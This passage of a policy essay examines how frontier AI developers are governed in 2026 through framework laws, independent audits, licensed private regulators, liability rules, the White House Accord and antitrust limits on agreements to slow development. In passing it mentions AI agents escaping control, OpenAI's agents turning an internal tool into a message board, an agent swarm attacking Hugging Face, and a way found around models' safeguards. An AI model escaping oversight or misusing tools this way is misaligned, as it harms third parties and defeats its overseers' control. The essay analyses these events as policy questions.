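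Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection had merit, since an engineer can learn very little from the phrase "unreasonable risk". But the rewritten section on frameworks contains no prohibition based on "unreasonable risk", so it is even less specific about how safe a model has to be.

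In Illinois, an auditor would have checked that Anthropic published the new policy on time with a justification, and that it had followed the old policy until then. The auditor has to recommend ways to comply better with the act, but doesn't have to say whether the new policy is less safe.

The EU had the best grounds to object. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it has to tell the AI Office about changes to its framework. Officials could have asked whether the framework still kept risks acceptable without the pledge. The Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risk also applies regardless of what a developer promises. The Commission could not yet enforce any of this in February 2026, but it has been able to since August. Anthropic might answer that other safeguards keep the risk acceptable without a pause. The phrase "state of the art" would not help the Commission much, because if all the leading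 developers drop the same pledge, a framework without it may still qualify.

A developer can also lower its safety standards without changing its framework. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that used such a clause would still be following its framework, so the 30-day rule would not apply.

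### What planning duties achieved elsewhere

The best-known study of planning duties, published by the economist Lori Bennear in 2007, concerns toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states had laws requiring factories to look for ways to reduce their use or release of these chemicals and to write a plan. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to write the plan but not to carry it out. Bennear used federal data on about 31,000 factories to compare changes in releases in states with and without such laws. Furman and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for stem-cell research.

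Bennear found that factories with planning duties reduced their releases by roughly 30 per cent more than other factories and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The extra reduction was no longer detectable after about six years.

This is encouraging because the states achieved a substantial improvement without telling any factory what to do. But the data came from the factories' own reports, and a factory did not have to report a chemical if it used less than a set amount. Bennear later estimated that up to 40 per cent of an apparent decline in Massachusetts might have come from factories that stopped reporting because their use had dropped below this level.

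The effect may fade because drawing up a first plan turns up cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve, and leaves fewer for later plans. Another possible explanation comes from Teubner, who, as Ubilla recounts, later came to think that contact between law and another field produces only temporary changes unless lasting institutions maintain that contact. An annual audit might be such an institution, but Bennear's study did not test this.

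A factory saves money by wasting less of a chemical, so its owners had a reason to carry out even a voluntary plan. A developer has a similar interest in preventing the theft of its weights. It has much less interest in delaying a profitable model, so Bennear's result is better evidence for requiring developers to plan for security than for relying on them to pause.

Oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico shows how planning duties can fail. Federal law required companies to write spill response plans, which a federal agency had to approve. BP's plan, approved in 2009, listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live in the Gulf. It also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. Several other oil companies had nearly identical plans, some of which also listed walruses.

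BP claimed in its spill response plan that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. In April 2010 its well under the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed for 87 days. The leak was far smaller than the plan's worst case, but skimming ships collected only about 3 per cent of the oil.

BP had an approved plan, as required. Nobody had tested whether the plan would work, and the officials who approved it had either not read it closely or not known enough to object. An AI agency that only approved frameworks could make the same mistake. Its staff would need to test the safeguards, for instance by asking a developer, without warning, to show how fast it could shut down an escaped agent.

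### What an audit can establish

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the significant new requirement "independent verification". Under the act, the auditor verifies "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which mainly means checking that the developer has a framework covering the ten topics, follows it and publishes the required reports.

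An auditor can establish with some confidence that a developer ran the tests it promised and that the required people approved a release. The act also requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. A developer is less likely to skip a test just before a launch if it knows someone will check.

An auditor can find that a company fully complied with its framework even if its models are unsafe, because the framework might promise only a test that every model passes. Other promises would require the auditor to judge safety. If a company promised to release a model only if the remaining risk was "low", the auditor would have to decide whether it was, although the law never says how low the risk must be.

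The act gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act gives officials the redacted copy but no clear right to the full one. METR's published work on Anthropic has shown that redactions can hide a great deal.

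Another difficulty is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories did the same, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine solid pollution. Independent engineers who took measurements for the researchers found that 59 per cent did.

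The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and their factories reduced their pollution.

Illinois has adopted only part of this remedy. A developer may not make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But a developer that dislikes the report can hire a different firm the next year, and with so few frontier developers to audit, losing one would hurt the first firm's business. The state could assign auditors itself and charge developers for them, as it already charges developers for administering the act. The repeat measurements would be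 harder to copy, because no instrument measures a model's safety.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield thinks existing self-regulation has a democratic deficit, because companies and industry bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, and a technical deficit, because there is no settled science for measuring or reducing that risk. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets to deal with both.

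The government would set the required outcome. In her example, a model must not make it easier for a non-state group to develop a biological weapon than it already is with existing non-AI tools. The government would license several private regulators to work out which tests and safeguards achieve that outcome, and every developer would have to hire one of them and follow its requirements. The private regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and better methods, and could raise money from investors to develop them. A regulator that failed to secure the outcome would lose its licence and all its customers.

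Hadfield's closest existing example is FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, must approve its rules. Unlike the regulators in Hadfield's plan, FINRA has no competitors, and the commission does not judge it mainly by outcomes.

Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid them. An official inquiry found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield answers that the private regulators she proposes would risk their whole business if the government found them too lax, and that investment would give them more expertise than a public agency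 whose budget depends on politicians. She claims only that they are probably no more likely than public regulators to be captured by industry, and may well be less likely.

Hadfield's answer depends on the government noticing laxity in time. Mortgage defaults show up within a few years, but a private regulator with poor tests for biological weapons might look successful for a decade, until an attack. The government would have to judge those tests before any disaster, so it would need much of the technical knowledge that Hadfield hopes to get from the market. She accepts that the plan's integrity depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. The threat to remove a licence would also be less credible in such a small market. If two private regulators oversaw ten developers and one regulator lost its licence, the other might not have enough staff to take over.

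Her plan still corrects the main fault of the American laws, because a developer could not change the required outcome. A private regulator could change its methods every month, while elected officials would decide how much risk to allow. The plan would probably work best at first for outcomes that testers can check repeatedly, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards.

### Has the decision only moved?

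Requiring developers by law to regulate themselves overcomes some limits of telling them exactly what to do. A developer can update its framework the day it learns of a new danger, and courts can enforce promises that used to depend on reputation alone.

The law does much less to limit how much risk developers accept. In the three American states, each developer chooses its own threshold, and the law requires it to disclose and follow that choice. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. In the EU, the developer decides first, but the Commission can now overrule it.

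A legislature could keep most of the flexibility and still limit what a developer may do alone. It could let stricter frameworks take effect at once, but make any weaker version wait 60 days while an agency decides whether to allow it. Comparing two versions of a framework is easier than judging from scratch whether a model is safe. Some revisions would still be hard to classify as stricter or weaker, such as Anthropic's, which removed a pledge but added regular reports.

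Developers would also promise less, since they could no longer withdraw a promise freely. The statute would therefore need to set a minimum, such as a short list of dangerous capabilities and a duty not to release a model that has them until specified safeguards are in place.

A common minimum would also ease the competitive pressure that made Anthropic's pledge hard to keep. A law that lets each developer write its own conditions for pausing does not reduce that pressure. If the same condition applied to every developer selling in the American or European market, a company that paused would know its competitors there had to stop at the same point.

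## Can liability or the threat of regulation do what a rule cannot?

A legislature has to set minimum standards for all developers in advance, and it cannot list every careless thing a developer might do. A court hearing a negligence claim doesn't need such a list, because it judges after an accident whether the company took reasonable care. For example, no statute mentions the internal tool that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board, but if the agents had used it to wipe a hospital's records, a judge could still ask whether a careful company would have monitored the tool.

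American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under the formula, an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose monitoring the tool costs $2 million and skipping it creates a 1 per cent chance of $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that skipped the monitoring would be negligent. A developer that expects judges to reason this way has a motive to monitor the tool before any official has heard of it. Negligence law also applies whether or not the company has sold the model.

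### Shavell's four factors

In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that whether society should rely on lawsuits or on rules made beforehand depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it may escape being sued, and what each method costs to run.

If a company understands its risks better than officials do, that is a reason to prefer liability to rules, because officials would demand the wrong precautions. Frontier developers usually have this advantage over regulators. The advantage is smaller for hidden aims in a model, which neither side understands. Officials who receive incident reports from every developer may also notice a pattern that no single company can see.

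Companies' limited ability to pay for damage is a reason to prefer regulation to liability. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

Regulation also works better than liability where a company may avoid a lawsuit because the harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. If a terrorist uses three chatbots to make a pathogen and investigators never find the conversations, the victims won't know which developer to sue. Requiring developers to keep logs would help, since logs that an inspector can read may also serve as evidence in court.

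Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors visit safe and unsafe companies alike. But there are only about ten frontier developers to inspect, so the saving is small, and a single trial about a failed model could occupy expert witnesses for years.

Liability suits moderate, traceable harms that developers know how to prevent, but becomes less adequate as the possible harm grows. Shavell favoured combining liability with regulation for many risks. He also argued that complying with regulation should not automatically protect a company from liability, because otherwise the company would never do more than the rules required.

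### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a developer owns $100 billion that a court could seize. Each year, its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. That is roughly the cost of 100,000 deaths at $10 million each, which is close to the value American agencies use. A safeguard costing $3 billion a year would remove the risk.

| | Everyone together | The developer |
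|---|---|---|
| Loss in a disaster | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard per year | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Result of buying it | Saves $7 billion | Loses $2 billion |

The safeguard is worth having, but a developer that considered only its liability would not buy it. A rule requiring the safeguard, backed by inspections and the threat of a fine or closure, would work before a disaster and would not depend on whether the company could pay for the damage.

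Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of losses on this scale in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion that month, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, but most of a company's market value consists of expected profits. Those profits would largely vanish after a disaster the company had caused, so the victims could not collect them.

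Compulsory insurance would help because insurers would inspect developers before covering them, but the amount it could pay out would be limited. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and together these provide only about $16 billion for an accident, a small fraction of the loss in the example.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the developer ignores $9 billion of expected harm a year. If its model also caused three minor accidents a year, each doing $10 million of damage, a court could add $3 billion to each award, making the safeguard worth buying. But each addition would be 300 times the actual loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Judges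 would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

### Liability law in the EU and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, the court may presume one, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

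The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies, and a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service. A company harmed by an escaped test model has to sue under national negligence law, which varies by country. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

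The United States has no general statute on AI liability, so most claims depend on state law. In the Florida case about a teenager's suicide, the judge let the family argue that the chatbot app was a defective product, but the case settled before a jury could decide whether it was. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which would matter a great deal if a system escaped. American negligence law still excludes many purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a week's sales because a botnet had disabled someone else's network might recover nothing, however careless the developer had been.

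Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force is examining how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. The force is a group of senior officials, separate from the Justice Department's similarly named unit. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it must report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027.

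Amodei wants to keep these laws. In his follow-up essay of 30 November, quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Shavell reached the same two conclusions. They carry some weight coming from Amodei, a likely defendant, though he supports liability only for companies that fail to take reasonable care, not strict liability for everything their models do.

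### The shadow of hierarchy

A government can also influence companies by threatening to pass a rule. They restrain themselves because they expect something worse if they don't. Fritz Scharpf, who debated steering with Luhmann, used the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for negotiation and self-regulation under the threat of state command.

Suppose voluntary testing would cost a developer $200 million a year and a strict law would cost it $1 billion. Testing pays if it lowers the chance of the law by more than 20 percentage points. If the legislature is deadlocked and the chance is already only 5 per cent, testing can't lower it enough to recover the cost. A developer may also hope that its rivals will do enough testing to satisfy legislators.

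In 1998, under threat of legislation from the European Commission if they failed, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Emissions fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, and the EU passed a binding limit in 2009. The threat may have produced part of the cut, and officials could tell that it was not enough because they could compare average emissions with the target.

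### What governments could threaten in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring. The same month his administration used export restrictions to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after finding a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide for several weeks, Minval Politika reports. Any developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing would have known that the government could restrict access to it.

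The administration was less clear about what it wanted, and a company can't restrain itself to avoid a penalty if it doesn't know what would trigger one. On 4 August the administration met the leading developers to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the rules stayed confidential and smaller laboratories were unhappy.

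On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to see that problems are fixed. The text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

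The White House did little to make that sound like a threat. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", Baker Botts reports, but it has no enforcement mechanism. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

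If companies make voluntary promises because they fear regulation (the "shadow of hierarchy"), they should promise little to a government that is unlikely to regulate. The Accord mostly fits this prediction. It sets no safety level that models must reach, and its signatories were already testing their models. It does commit companies such as Meta and xAI to using outside auditors, which no federal law requires. But Illinois had already passed a law requiring annual audits from 2028, so the companies may have been responding more to the states than to Washington.

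Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then too. These dates make it possible to check which companies have kept their promises. If a company announced an auditor and never hired one, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also have grounds to sue it for deceiving customers, so the Accord may be slightly more enforceable than it looks.

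### A developer that asks for a rule

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He wanted companies to start immediately because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

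*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic had done voluntarily. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

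If a new generation of models took 120 days to develop and all the work on it needed the previous model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 per cent. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models. Anthropic is asking the law to impose several times as much delay on everyone as it accepts when acting alone.

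Other evidence suggests that voluntary restraint has limits. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November. Thezvi writes that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property.

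The shadow of hierarchy explains only part of this. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, which makes federal legislation more likely, and a company might want credit for showing restraint beforehand. But a company trying to avoid a law would be unlikely to publish an outline of one. Amodei's stated reason is that regulation also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that he wants to burden newcomers. His plan spares small companies by applying only to frontier ones, but a start-up would bear the full cost of compliance just as it began to catch up. He may have both motives, but the rule would deserve the same scrutiny either way.

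### Britain's missing model

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro adds that similar American organisations did get access and that the institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

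Anthropic has not explained its decision, saying only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Minval Politika reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked the company to hold the model back, but nobody has confirmed this. If they were right, Anthropic put the wishes of Washington, which had shut its models out of foreign markets in June, ahead of those of Britain, which could only ask. Either way, the case shows that Britain had no legal powers or pending bill with which to threaten the company.

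### When competitors agree to slow down

A developer is free to slow its own work, but it may break competition law if it agrees with rivals that all of them will slow down. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason", but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that no safety justification is likely to save a slowdown agreement that a court treats as automatically illegal.

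In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense for an agreement among competitors. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors may not defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could reply that they would still compete on price and quality, and that they want time for specified safety work. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view an agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a collective slowdown. A federal statute on cooperative research partially protects such joint projects by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason, which weighs their actual effects on competition.

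Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued the companies behind them. The Associated Press covered the case on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the four plaintiffs say that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable and that the companies began coordinating in July, when the leading laboratories signed a statement about competitive pressure. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because companies don't break the law merely by making similar choices. Publicly supporting a rival's essay is weak proof of an agreement, though it would have been more cautious to say nothing.

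Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology. A pacing agreement would differ in holding back a danger rather than a safeguard, and Article 101(3) allows restrictions that are indispensable to technical progress and benefit consumers. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they don't keep new companies out of the market.

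Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that competition law prevents the restraint that safety requires. Each company might be willing to slow down if its rivals did, but none can ask the others for a promise without legal risk. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support", and a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight mentions waivers of antitrust restrictions. AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't need to wait for one.

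American officials have been hostile to the request. The administration called it "moat-digging", according to the title of the Law360 article. Baker Botts reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also reject the exemption as a ruse. This suspicion is reasonable for a broad exemption, which would let the companies decide privately how fast to go and whom to admit.

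The Defense Production Act offers a precedent for a narrower version. It lets companies make a government-approved agreement for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not work. Congress wrote the provision mainly to help industry supply what the country needs, so it may not fit an agreement to produce less. A new statute could copy its safeguards and open the agreement to newcomers.

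Even with an antitrust exemption, any developer could refuse to join an agreement to wait. A statutory waiting period would bind every developer without requiring rivals to agree on anything. American antitrust law also protects competitors who jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would restrict competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore lawfully ask Congress together for a 60-day wait, but they would take a serious legal risk by promising each other to wait.
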